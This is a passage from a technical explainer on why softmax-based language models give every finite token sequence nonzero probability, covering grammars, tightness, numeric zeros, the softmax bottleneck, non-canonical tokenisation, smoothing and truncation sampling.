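# Why language models give every token sequence some probability, and what that means for controlling their outputs

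## Grammars and probability distributions as descriptions of a language

An autoregressive language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one small unit at a time, drawing each unit from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. People who build on these models often want guarantees about the output, for instance that it will always be valid program code or never include a working recipe for a poison. Such guarantees are hard to reconcile with a probability distribution. A comparison with formal grammars, an older way of describing languages, helps explain why. A formal grammar is a finite set of rules that decides for every string whether it belongs to the language.

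Both descriptions start from tokens. A token is one unit of text, usually a piece of a word in today's models, though whole words work equally well in examples. The vocabulary is the finite set of all tokens. A string, or sequence, is any finite row of tokens, whether or not it makes sense. Because strings have no maximum length, even a tiny vocabulary gives infinitely many of them. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) adds an end-of-sequence token (EOS) to the vocabulary, only to mark where a string stops. A prefix is all the tokens before the next one. For a chatbot, the prefix is the user's prompt plus the part of the reply the model has produced so far.

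### A grammar of five rules

The most familiar formal grammars are context-free grammars. Each rule has a single category on its left and, on its right, the categories or words that may replace it. Moore (1999), in *Using Natural-Language Knowledge Sources in Speech Recognition*, gives a specimen for English with five rules:

```
S  → NP VP     (sentence: noun phrase, then verb phrase)
NP → Det N     (noun phrase: determiner, then noun)
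NP → NP PP     (noun phrase: noun phrase, then prepositional phrase)
PP → P NP      (prepositional phrase: preposition, then noun phrase)
VP → V NP      (verb phrase: verb, then noun phrase)
```

Suppose the grammar's determiners are "the" and "a", its nouns are "dog", "cat" and "garden", its only verb is "chased" and its only preposition is "in".

The string "the dog chased the cat" belongs to the language because it can be derived from S. The first rule rewrites S as a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The second rule rewrites the noun phrase as a determiner and a noun, which can be "the dog". The last rule rewrites the verb phrase as a verb, which can be "chased", and another noun phrase, which can become "the cat" by the second rule.

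The grammar does not generate the same five words in the order "dog the chased cat the". Every sentence of this grammar begins with a noun phrase, and every noun phrase, however long, begins with a determiner, because the third rule only adds material after an existing noun phrase. No derivation can produce a string that starts with "dog", so the first word is enough to exclude the string.

The third and fourth rules can apply repeatedly, because a noun phrase may contain a prepositional phrase, which contains a noun phrase. These five lines therefore cover an infinite set of sentences. But the grammar only accepts or rejects a string, and it accepts "the garden chased the dog" just as it accepts "the dog chased the cat". As Moore points out, a model of this type cannot choose between two strings that it classes as possible, even when one is far more likely than the other.

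It also leaves out nearly all of English, and adding the missing parts is laborious. Moore uses subject-verb agreement as an example. English has three persons and two numbers, so a context-free grammar that enforces agreement needs six kinds of noun phrase, six kinds of verb phrase and six versions of the first rule. Distinguishing questions from statements multiplies the categories again. Linguists invented more compact notations to limit this growth, but people still have to write the rules.

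### The same strings under a probability distribution

Du and colleagues define a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings. Each string has a probability between zero and one, and the probabilities sum to one. An autoregressive model computes a string's probability by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, and then multiplying by the probability of EOS after the full string.

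Some invented figures make this concrete. Imagine a model over the seven words above that looks only at the previous word. It gives every word, and EOS, a probability of at least 0.01 in every position, and it shares out the rest among the natural continuations. For "the dog chased the cat" the six factors might be

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0065.

In "dog the chased cat the" every step is an odd one, the final stop after "the" included, so the product is 0.01 multiplied by itself six times, or one in a trillion. The first string is about six billion times as probable as the second. (With a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens both numbers would be minute, and "large" would only mean large by comparison.)

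The support of a distribution is the set of strings to which it gives a probability greater than zero, however small. This little model's support is every finite string over its vocabulary, including ungrammatical ones. The valid set is the set of strings that some stated rule accepts. Here it contains the sentences that the five rules can derive, which are a small part of the support. Today's neural models also give every finite string over their vocabulary some probability, because softmax, the function that turns their scores into probabilities, returns only positive values.

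### Hard zeros and no zeros

A grammar can have probabilities attached to its rules and still exclude every string it excluded before, so the contrast is not between rules and probabilities.

A probabilistic context-free grammar does this. Each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of all rules with the same left-hand side sum to one. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses, and the probability of a string is the sum over its derivations. Suppose a noun phrase expands by the second rule with probability 0.8 and by the third with 0.2, "the" has probability 0.6 among determiners, and "dog" and "cat" each have 0.4 among nouns. Every other choice in our sentence is forced, so it has probability one. Then "the dog" contributes 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.192, "the cat" contributes the same, and the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.037.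 The shuffled string has no derivation, so its probability is exactly zero whatever the rule probabilities are. Abney's *Statistical Methods and Linguistics* describes grammars of this sort as a supplement to the ordinary grammar underneath them, not a rejection of it, which seems right.

Models that predict one symbol at a time can also give some strings a probability of exactly zero. Du and colleagues give a small example with the letters a and b in which, once a b appears, only more b's can follow and the string can never end. Every finite string containing a b therefore has probability zero, even though no explicit rule forbids the letter.

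A probabilistic description of a language can still forbid strings by giving them probability zero. The property that matters for control is whether it excludes any strings this way. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, note that on some theories an ideal grammar of a speaker's competence would give probability zero to every ungrammatical string. Language models give every string a nonzero probability. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether those probabilities can distinguish grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, a debate still shaped by Noam Chomsky's 1957 argument for keeping grammaticality and probability apart.

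### Why engineers moved away from hand-written rules

Speech recognition was one of the first fields where hard zeros did visible damage, and the arithmetic shows why. A statistical recogniser hears an acoustic signal A and looks for the word string W that maximises

P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound. The second, P(W), comes from the language model and measures how likely anyone was to say them. If P(W) is zero, the product is zero. Moore concludes that a hand-written grammar will always leave some real utterances "out of grammar", because no expert can foresee everything that people will say to a system. The recogniser gets these utterances wrong however clear the recording.

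*The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) describes the first task of IBM's speech recognition group, which Frederick Jelinek ran from 1972. The group controlled what speakers said by using an artificial grammar called New Raleigh, a network of states with a word list on each transition. The grammar chose transitions and words at random with equal probability, producing sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Speakers read these aloud in a soundproofed room, and the recogniser searched only among sentences that the network could generate. This probabilistic model gave all other sentences zero probability, which did no harm because speakers kept to the script.

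Around 1978 the group turned to natural sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Nobody knew the true P(W) for these sentences. The linguist Stan Petrick told his colleagues not to worry, "I will just make a little grammar", but he never did. The group settled for trigrams, which estimate each word's probability from the two words before it by counting triples in a body of text. This again produced zero probabilities, because speakers used triples that the text did not contain, and the recogniser was bound to make an error on each of those. The group fixed this with smoothing, which moves some probability to events never seen in training.

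The IBM researchers found trigrams crude and were "sure" (the scare quotes are Jelinek's) that a grammatical approach would do better. In 1987 they commissioned a large collection of parsed English sentences to learn a grammar from it statistically.

It is hard to isolate how much accuracy a recogniser loses when a grammar gives some strings zero probability. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Language Modelling* reproduces a 1988 result on a task with a vocabulary of 997 words. The recogniser got 29.4% of words wrong with no language model, 6.3% with a list of permitted word pairs, and 4.2% with probabilities for all word pairs. But a finite-state network had generated the test sentences, so a list of permitted pairs could in principle cover every one of them. The drop from 6.3% to 4.2% therefore probably came more from ranking the permitted strings than from allowing the others. The list alone produced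 most of the reduction in errors, so hard rules can work well when a language really is closed.

Even a large hand-written grammar can fail on most open text. The English Resource Grammar, under development at Stanford since 1993, was among the largest of its day. In *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, Baldwin, Bender and colleagues ran the July 2003 version, which had 77 phrase structure rules and about 10,500 dictionary entries, on 20,000 strings from a general collection of written British English. The grammar's dictionary covered every word in only 32% of the strings. The grammar found at least one analysis for 57% of those, and the correct analysis was among those found for 83% of the strings it could analyze. It therefore produced a correct analysis for about 15% of the sample.

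That figure is a little unfair to the grammar. Most of the loss came from a small dictionary, and the developers had built the grammar for conversations about scheduling and e-commerce email, where it typically covered upwards of 80% of new material. Among strings whose words were all in the dictionary, Baldwin and colleagues attributed 40% of the failures to missing entries for other uses of those words (the grammar might list "table" as a noun but not as a verb) and 39% to missing constructions, such as the one in "He's a hell of a nice guy." Only 11% came from what they call garbage strings, which were either ungrammatical or just runs of names and numbers, so the strings this grammar rejected were usually good English.

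Looser rules would reject fewer sentences, but they allow too many analyses of a sentence, a problem the five-rule grammar already has. A noun phrase followed by two prepositional phrases has two derivations, since the second phrase can attach to everything before it or only to the nearest noun. Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, counted how fast the number of analyses grows. "Put the block in the box on the table" has two readings. A third prepositional phrase makes it five and a fourth makes it fourteen, following the Catalan numbers. With nine such phrases, their parser found 4,862 analyses for one sentence. The English Resource Grammar averaged 64 analyses for strings of ten to twenty words.

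Most of these readings never occur to a human reader. Abney observes that by ordinary rules of English, "John saw Mary" is also a noun phrase, referring to a Mary associated with a type of saw called a John saw. He compares adding rules to exclude such readings to squeezing a balloon, because each rule that removes an absurd reading also excludes a legitimate sentence somewhere else. For example, standard grammars require an adjective to come before a noun that modifies another noun, but this rule excludes the legitimate phrase "highland igneous formations", where the noun "highland" comes before the adjective "igneous".

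Ambiguity and missing coverage have different remedies. A probabilistic context-free grammar is enough to handle ambiguity, because the weights on its rules let a parser favor the sensible reading while still allowing the absurd one. Weights do not help with missing coverage, because a sentence that the rules cannot produce still gets zero probability. The remedy is either to write more rules or to use a model that does not assign zeros. Writing rules did go a long way. The 2023 release notes of DELPH-IN's *English Resource Grammar* report coverage of 93.77% on 100,000 items, which leaves about one in sixteen without an analysis. Those items come from the project's own annotated collections, which its developers use to improve the grammar, so the figure is not directly comparable with the test on unfamiliar text two decades earlier.

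Moore notes that statistical models also had drawbacks. They need large amounts of text resembling the intended use, which a new application may not have, and a trigram model will readily mistake "the father of the bride" for "the father of the bribe" because it predicts each word from only the two before it. Much larger models trained on much more text have since eased both problems, but they still give every token sequence a nonzero probability.

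Most of this history is about systems, such as recognisers and parsers, that process strings people have already produced. If such a system wrongly gives a string zero probability, it fails on good input. Hu and colleagues make a similar argument about present models. They say that any realistic application has to cope with ungrammatical utterances, so giving them zero probability would be a defect. But when a model generates text, it may emit any string that has nonzero probability. A programmer who needs a valid file every time would want invalid files to have zero probability, but the model's construction gives no string zero probability.

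## How next-token scores give every sequence a positive probability

### From a prefix to a probability

An autoregressive model repeats one calculation for every token it produces. A neural network, today nearly always a transformer, computes a hidden state from the prefix. The hidden state is a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. For each token in the vocabulary, the output layer holds a list of weights of the same length. It multiplies the hidden state by these weights, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the token's logit, a raw score that can be any real number.

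Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of them all:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary.

Take a vocabulary of two words, "yes" and "no", plus EOS, and suppose the network computes logits of 1, 0.5 and −1.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
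|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 2.718 | 0.574 |
| no | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.348 |
| EOS | −1 | 0.368 | 0.078 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for "yes" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "no", so "yes" is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable. This ratio would be the same if all three logits were ten points higher.

The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the network again, until it draws EOS. A real network would compute new logits for each new prefix. If the scores simply repeat, multiplying the steps as before (the chain rule of probability) gives

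P(no no EOS) = 0.348 × 0.348 × 0.078 ≈ 0.0094.

Without the last factor, the product is 0.121, which is the probability that the output begins with "no no", whether it stops there or continues.

### Why no finite sequence gets zero

The exponential of any finite logit is greater than zero, though it can be tiny (e^−30 is about 10^−13). The softmax denominator is a sum of finitely many such exponentials, so it is positive and finite too. Every next-token probability is one of these exponentials divided by that sum, so it is also positive. The probability of a finite sequence is the product of finitely many next-token probabilities, and is therefore positive.

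The proof doesn't depend on what the model has learned. A network with random weights and a fully trained one both give positive probability to every finite sequence over the vocabulary. Training can change these probabilities by enormous factors, but it cannot reduce any of them to zero.

How small can a probability get? Suppose that at some step the highest logit, M, exceeds the lowest by at most G. Every token's logit is then at least M − G, so the numerator in softmax is at least exp(M − G). The denominator has V terms, one for each token in the vocabulary, and none is larger than exp(M), so it is at most V × exp(M). Dividing the first by the second gives a floor:

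P(token) ≥ exp(−G) / V.

In the small example, G is 2 and V is 3, so the floor is 0.045, and the least likely token, EOS, has probability 0.078. With a gap of 30 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the floor is about 10^−18. A token's probability gets that low only if nearly all the other tokens tie for the highest score. If a single token has almost all the probability, a token 30 points below it has about 10^−13.

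The lower bound on a sequence's probability is the product of the lower bounds for its tokens. If each of 100 tokens and the EOS that follows has a probability of 10^−18, the whole string has a probability of about 10^−1818, so nobody will ever see that particular string. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens makes 10^500 strings of 100 tokens, most of them nonsense, and the proof doesn't limit the total probability of the nonsense strings.

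A probability of exactly zero would require an infinite gap between logits. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) illustrates this with a transformer whose weights are set by construction, not by training. Valid next tokens always have higher logits than invalid ones, but the invalid tokens still get some probability. The paper reduces this probability by multiplying the output weights by a constant, and it reaches zero only in the limit as the constant goes to infinity. In the yes/no example, multiplying the logits by 10 lowers the probability of EOS from 0.078 to about 2 × 10^−9, and multiplying them by 100 lowers it to about 10^−87.

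### Whether generation ever stops

Even if every finite string has a positive probability, these probabilities may sum to less than one, because the model might generate tokens forever. A model is tight if all its probability falls on finite strings, so that generation ends with probability one. The yes/no model with repeating scores is tight. It has a 0.922 chance of continuing at each step, so the chance that it is still going after 100 tokens is 0.922^100, or about 0.0003, and this chance approaches zero as the number of tokens grows.

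A chance of stopping at every step is not enough, as Du and colleagues show with a very small recurrent network (an older design that carries a running state from one token to the next). Its vocabulary has one letter, a, plus EOS. The state counts the letters so far, the logit of a equals the count, and the logit of EOS stays at zero. The probability of stopping is therefore 1/2 at first, then 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on. It never reaches zero, but it falls so fast that the chance of never stopping,

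0.5 × 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.95 × …,

levels off at about 0.298. The finite strings sum to only about 0.702, and the rest of the probability belongs to an endless row of a's. Each finite string still has a positive probability, but by Du and colleagues' definition the network is not a language model.

The outcome depends on how quickly the chance of stopping declines. In Du and colleagues' second network, it falls more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving n steps is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which equals 1/(n + 1) and goes to zero, so generation ends with probability 1 and the network is tight. In general, a model is tight exactly when its stopping probabilities, each conditional on generation having reached that step, add up to infinity or one of them equals 1. Du and colleagues credit this condition to earlier work by Meister and others. Some of the stopping probabilities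 can be zero. For example, a model that stops with probability 0.1 at every second step and never at the steps between is also tight.

Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer come from a bounded region. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, which stay within bounds however many vectors are averaged. The other operations are continuous, so they also keep bounded inputs bounded. After a fixed number of layers, the hidden state and the logits therefore stay within bounds that do not depend on the length of the prefix. This means the gap G has a maximum for each model, and the floor from the previous section applies to EOS at every step. Because the chance of stopping never falls below that floor, the model eventually stops with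 probability 1. The argument fails for some recurrent networks because their computation gets deeper with every token, and the state can grow without limit.

This guarantees that outputs are finite, but not that they are short. A lower bound of 10^−18 on the probability of EOS still allows an average output as long as 10^18 tokens.

### Exact zeros in running software

The proof that every probability is positive assumes exact real numbers, but computers store approximations. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10^−45. Software usually subtracts the highest logit from all the others before taking exponentials, so the top token's exponential is 1, and the exponential of any token more than about 104 points below it rounds to zero. In the 16-bit format called half precision, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10^−8, and exponentials round to zero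 at a gap of a little over 17 points. A token 30 points below the top therefore has a positive probability in the 32-bit format but zero probability in half precision.

Drawing tokens adds a further limit. One common method lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, picks a random point, and chooses the token whose stretch contains it. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, so if the stretch for a token with probability 10^−18 begins there, it rounds to zero width and the software cannot draw that token.

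These zeros are real but of little use for control, because they follow no rule about content. They depend on the number format, the hardware and even the order of the vocabulary, and a token that rounds to zero after one prefix may be likely after another. Other zeros are only apparent and come from multiplying many probabilities together. A hundred tokens with probability 0.3 each have a joint probability of about 10^−52, which is too small for the 32-bit format, although the model could easily produce them. Software avoids this by adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

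Developers can also create zeros on purpose by setting a token's logit to minus infinity. That is not a real number, so the proof no longer applies and softmax returns exactly zero. They can do this with entries that only pad the vocabulary to a convenient size, or with tokens that they reserve for internal use, and masks that follow a grammar extend the same trick. (There are also sparse alternatives to softmax that can return zeros without a mask.)

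A length limit excludes infinitely many strings, since a system that stops after a set number of tokens can never produce a longer output. It also changes the probabilities of the remaining outputs. If the yes/no system stops after two tokens, whether or not it has drawn EOS, it returns "no no" with probability 0.121 instead of 0.0094. A limit can also make invalid files more common, because a file that is cut off is usually missing its closing brackets.

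In practice, therefore, every sequence of unmasked tokens within the length limit has a positive probability, except where rounding makes it zero.

### What a narrow output layer rules out

The output layer also limits which combinations of logits the model can produce, but this limit does not make any probability zero. Each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, and there are far fewer of these entries than tokens in the vocabulary, so the logits cannot all vary independently. In the training experiments in *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), for example, the hidden state had at most 4,096 entries and the vocabulary had 49,152 tokens.

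This restriction is called the softmax bottleneck, after *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). The true log-probabilities form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. The table's rank is the largest number of columns you can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The paper proves that if the rank exceeds the size of the hidden state by more than one, the model's distribution must be wrong in at least one context, whatever its weights. It hypothesizes that natural language has such a high rank. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) reports a similar low-rank structure in the logits of longer sequences, not only of single tokens.

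A hidden state with just one entry, h, is enough to show the effect. Let the weights of "yes", "no" and EOS be 1, 0.5 and −1, so that the logits are h, 0.5h and −h. With h = 1, these are the logits of the earlier example. "Yes" has the highest logit if h is positive, and EOS does if h is negative. "No" is never the most likely token, and its probability never exceeds about 0.363, but that probability is never zero because 0.5h is finite for every finite h. A program that always picks the top token will therefore never write "no", while one that samples from the probabilities sometimes will.

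Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for tokens that can never rank first in real models. Each token's weights can be treated as a point in space, and a token can never rank first if its point lies inside the smallest convex shape containing the other tokens' points. This condition applies to models that don't add a constant to each logit, though the paper's method also covers models that do. In an example with four tokens and a hidden state of two entries, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. Of the 143 translation models they tested, 13 had tokens that could never rank first, mostly rare and noisy entries. They found no such tokens in the seven language models they tested.

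A given model still cannot produce most complete rankings of a large vocabulary. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) argues that the set of rankings a model can produce is distinctive enough to identify it. It is less clear how much this restriction reduces quality. In *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even an output layer with random weights can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. The distortion then falls mainly on the unlikely tokens, which may be harmless for ordinary text but is less reassuring for anyone concerned with how unlikely those tokens are.

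None of these restrictions makes a probability zero. *Autoregressive Ranking* (2026) shows that a sufficiently flexible model whose output weights have full rank can produce any strictly positive distribution over its tokens. Even without the bottleneck, the model still gives every token a positive probability.

The narrow layer may also make it harder for training to push probability away from invalid tokens. Godey and Artzi tested this on an artificial language in which every string repeats a single token. They prove that a transformer with a hidden state of only two entries could predict this language with arbitrarily small error. They then trained models with a hidden state of 576 entries on vocabularies of different sizes. With a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens, the sample they print repeats its first token perfectly. With 131,072 tokens, the sample contains many wrong tokens, although each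 token should have appeared in training about 300 times. They attribute the failure to the output layer weakening the correction signal that training sends back through it. In several public models, they measured that the layer removes 95–99% of the signal's magnitude.

### Token sequences that no training text contains

We might expect a model to learn a rule almost perfectly if its training data never broke it. One such rule comes from the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The most common design, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes (roughly, characters) and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. It always splits a given text in the same way, and the result is called the text's canonical tokenisation. For example, the tokeniser of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, encodes "thanks" as a single token. Its vocabulary also contains "tha",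 "n" and "ks", which together spell "thanks", but the tokeniser never splits the word this way, so that sequence is a non-canonical tokenisation.

Developers run all training text through the tokeniser, so a non-canonical sequence cannot occur in the training data. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that under byte-pair encoding a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is. A list of forbidden pairs therefore completely defines the canonical sequences, much as a list of permitted word pairs defined the language of the 1988 speech recognition test.

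Softmax still gives every non-canonical sequence a positive probability, and there are many of them. Even "Hello, world" has hundreds of tokenisations, and Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Tokens?* that the number grows exponentially with the text's length.

Vieira and colleagues measured the effect in three sizes of GPT-2 and three of Meta's Llama models. They report log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to real text, in bits per string. If Z is the probability that a string from the model is canonical, removing all non-canonical strings and rescaling the rest lowers the log loss by −log₂ Z. The reduction was 1.9 bits for the smallest GPT-2 and 1.4 bits for Llama 3.1 8B, so Z is about 0.27 and 0.38 respectively. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest Z of the six, about 0.55. Nearly three quarters of the smallest GPT-2's probability, and over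 60% of Llama 3.1 8B's, therefore falls on sequences that break the tokeniser's rule somewhere.

These shares look alarming partly because they are for whole strings, and a single error is enough to disqualify a string. Vieira and colleagues capped GPT-2's strings at 1,024 tokens because the model tends to generate very long ones. Over that length, a leak of only about 0.13% of the probability per token would bring Z down to 0.27. The researchers expect GPT-2's rate to be much lower without the cap, whereas the Llama models' rates settled after about 256 tokens. Individual errors are also rare. Even the most frequent forbidden pair in the smallest GPT-2, "ri" followed by "eros", appeared only about four times per thousand strings. If both sets of figures are right, the leak consists of a very large number of different improbable pairs. The researchers found no clear pattern in which pairs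 the models get wrong.

The canonical tokenisation of a text is usually, but not always, the most likely one. For the opening of a Wikipedia article about the actor Robert Boulter, it accounts for only 2.7% of the probability that GPT-2 gives the text, and it ranks fourth among the tokenisations that Vieira and colleagues enumerated. The true probability of a text is the sum over all its tokenisations, so the usual practice of scoring only the canonical one underestimates it.

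A reader would rarely notice any of this, since a non-canonical sequence decodes to ordinary text, but the model has to continue from it. A network can do so because it computes logits for any prefix, unlike a grammar, which has no continuation for a prefix outside its language. Zheng and colleagues tested how well models handle such sequences by splitting prompts in random non-canonical ways. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, chat models kept 73% to 93% of their normal performance, depending on the model, and consistently wrote their answers in canonical tokens. That is compatible with the measurements of Vieira and colleagues, because a leak of a fraction of a percent per token would hardly show in a short answer. Base models, which have learned from text but had no further training for behaviour, did much worse. Given prompts split into single characters, they produced misspelt text such as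 "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model treat the odd tokens as spelling mistakes, and that base models then imitate them.

Vieira and colleagues propose two fixes. The first leaves the model's weights unchanged and conditions on the rule that strings must be canonical. The exact version restricts the model's distribution to canonical strings and rescales it to sum to one, which preserves their relative probabilities. One way to sample from it is to generate whole strings and discard the non-canonical ones, which takes 1/Z attempts on average, or about four for the smallest GPT-2. An approximation that takes less computation masks, at each step, every token that would form a forbidden pair with the previous one. This also excludes every non-canonical string, but it changes the relative probabilities of the canonical ones.

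Both versions provably improve the fit to canonical text or leave it unchanged. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of Wikipedia articles, the log loss fell from 248.2 bits per string to 246.8 with the exact method and to 245.8 with the mask. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the exact method lowered the loss from 161.5 to 160.1, while the mask made no visible difference.

The second repair builds the mask into the output layer and then trains the model further. This is meant to free weights that had been enforcing the tokeniser's rule for other uses. Vieira and colleagues tried this with the two smaller GPT-2 models and compared them with unmasked versions given the same extra training. The gain was at most 0.3 bits per string, on totals of about 130 to 330 bits. They think training with the mask from the start might achieve more, but they did not test it.

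In both repairs the mask or filter creates the zeros, and its designers have to state the rule correctly. The tokenisers of GPT-2 and Llama first cut text into chunks with hand-written patterns, which complicates even the simple test on pairs. In GPT-2, two separate newline tokens in a row are canonical when a letter follows them but not at the end of a text. The test of Vieira and colleagues therefore rejected some canonical pairs, and they had to add a list of exceptions. A mask with such an error gives zero probability to good text, as the hand-written speech grammars did.

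## Why training avoids zeros and sampling restores them

Softmax cannot return a zero, but developers could replace it with a function that can. However, training reduces a penalty called log loss, which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a token that comes next in the training text.

### One unseen word pair

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 1 bit for a token with probability 1/2 and about 10 bits for one with probability 1/1,000. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, and at zero it is infinite. A text's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so one zero makes the total infinite however good the other predictions were. Perplexity, the usual published measure, is 2 raised to the average loss per token, so it becomes infinite too.

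A small count table shows how easily this happens. Suppose the whole training text is "the dog chased the cat", "the cat chased a dog" and "a dog chased the cat". A bigram model estimates each word's probability from only the word before it. Each row of the table lists how often each word followed a given word.

| Previous word | the | a | dog | cat | chased | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
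| the | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| chased | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing a count by its row's total gives a probability, so "dog" follows "the" with probability 1/4. A new sentence, "the dog chased a cat", then gets

2/3 × 1/4 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 0 × 2/3 = 0.

The training text contains every word of this sentence but never has "cat" after "a", and that one missing pair gives the whole sentence a probability of zero.

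The simplest form of smoothing repairs this by interpolation, which means mixing the counted probabilities with a uniform distribution. There are six possible next tokens, so the uniform distribution gives each of them 1/6. With a weight of 0.9 on the counts and 0.1 on the uniform distribution, "cat" after "a" gets 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/6, or about 0.017. The sentence now has probability

0.617 × 0.242 × 0.617 × 0.317 × 0.017 × 0.617 ≈ 0.0003,

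and a log loss of 11.7 bits, about half of it from "a cat".

The repair takes a little probability from everything the model had already seen. "The dog chased the cat" falls from 0.037 to 0.024, which adds only 0.6 bits to its loss, while sequences that had zero probability no longer have infinite loss. But the mixture gives "a chased" the same probability as "a cat", because the counts contain neither.

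### The same pressure on neural models

A neural network uses similar internal representations for similar words instead of keeping a table of counts, so what it learns about "house" also affects its predictions for "home". It can therefore give "a cat" far more probability than "a chased" without having seen either. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) argues that neural language models still need something like smoothing.

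Their argument starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P*(x) is the true probability that token x comes next and P(x) is the model's, the divergence is

KL = sum over all tokens x of P*(x) × log(P*(x) / P(x)).

This is the extra log loss that the model incurs on average because its probabilities differ from the true ones. If a token can occur and the model gives it zero probability, the sum is infinite. A token that cannot occur adds nothing to the sum, whatever probability the model gives it. Giving probability to such tokens raises the loss only indirectly, by leaving less for the tokens that can occur. If the model gives impossible tokens a total probability of 0.5% and scales the others down in proportion, its loss rises by −log₂ 0.995, or about 0.007 bits per token.

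A model can therefore reach a low loss on new text either by identifying exactly which tokens are impossible after each prefix, which is hard because language is so complex, or by giving every token a little probability. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that common training practice encourages the second. Developers often train a model on each text only once, so at every step it has to predict text it has not seen before.

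They turn this into a simple picture of a neural model after any prefix:

P(x) = λ × P*(x) + (1 − λ) × Q(x).

Here Q is a smoothing distribution close to uniform, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula has the same form as the repaired bigram table, with the true distribution in place of the counts.

This picture depends on four assumptions. The true distribution must give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Q must give every token a probability within a small fixed percentage of 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. The weight λ must never fall below some constant near 1, for which Hewitt and colleagues suggest 0.8. There must also be less smoothing where many different words could come next, which they call "probably the most tenuous assumption". Under these conditions, an impossible token gets all its probability from Q. With λ at least 0.8 and a vocabulary of 50,000, that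 is at most about 0.2/50,000, or four in a million, so any token with more must be possible under the true distribution.

This idealisation dates from 2022 and was tested on GPT-2. Nobody can observe P* or Q directly, and it isn't clear what the true distribution of a language is. The idea of a true distribution behind the training text is even harder to apply to a chatbot that has been further trained for behaviour. The tokeniser's rule allows a partial check, though, because we can use it to identify some true zeros. The probability that the smallest GPT-2 gave to forbidden token pairs was apparently spread thinly and without a clear pattern, roughly as near-uniform noise would be.

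### What a small leak costs when sampling

A little probability on bad tokens can make a long sample likely to contain one, even though it hardly affects the loss. Suppose 0.5% of the probability falls on bad tokens at every step. The chance of drawing 400 tokens without a bad one is 0.995^400, or about 13%, so the chance of drawing at least one is about 87%. The same 0.5% raises the log loss of a 400-token text by only 2.9 bits in total.

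How much one bad token matters depends on whether the model can recover from it. Hewitt and colleagues show an extreme case with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. They trained it on 10,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, and sampled from it with and without smoothing it with the uniform distribution. The unsmoothed model's output is locally coherent, and their sample is a chatty passage about a small drone's flight controller. The smoothed model's sample begins as a plausible medical sentence, but it never recovers after a stray word and soon contains strings like "Volvo compositionsbackground prostate".

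The stray word creates a four-word history that never occurred in training. There are no counts for that history, so the next word also comes from the uniform distribution, and the history after that is unseen too. Our bigram model would recover at once, because it uses only the previous word, and every word occurred in training. Practical n-gram systems also used shorter histories when a long one was missing. Neural models can compute sensible scores for prefixes that weren't in their training data, so the demonstration exaggerates how much a stray word affects them. Still, Hewitt and colleagues expect a model's estimates to be worse after an implausible token, which makes further errors more likely.

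### Rules for cutting off the tail

Truncation sets the probability of unlikely next tokens to zero when sampling, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they again add up to one. Hewitt and colleagues describe it as desmoothing, an attempt to recover the tokens that are possible under the true distribution. The main rules differ in which tokens they keep:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
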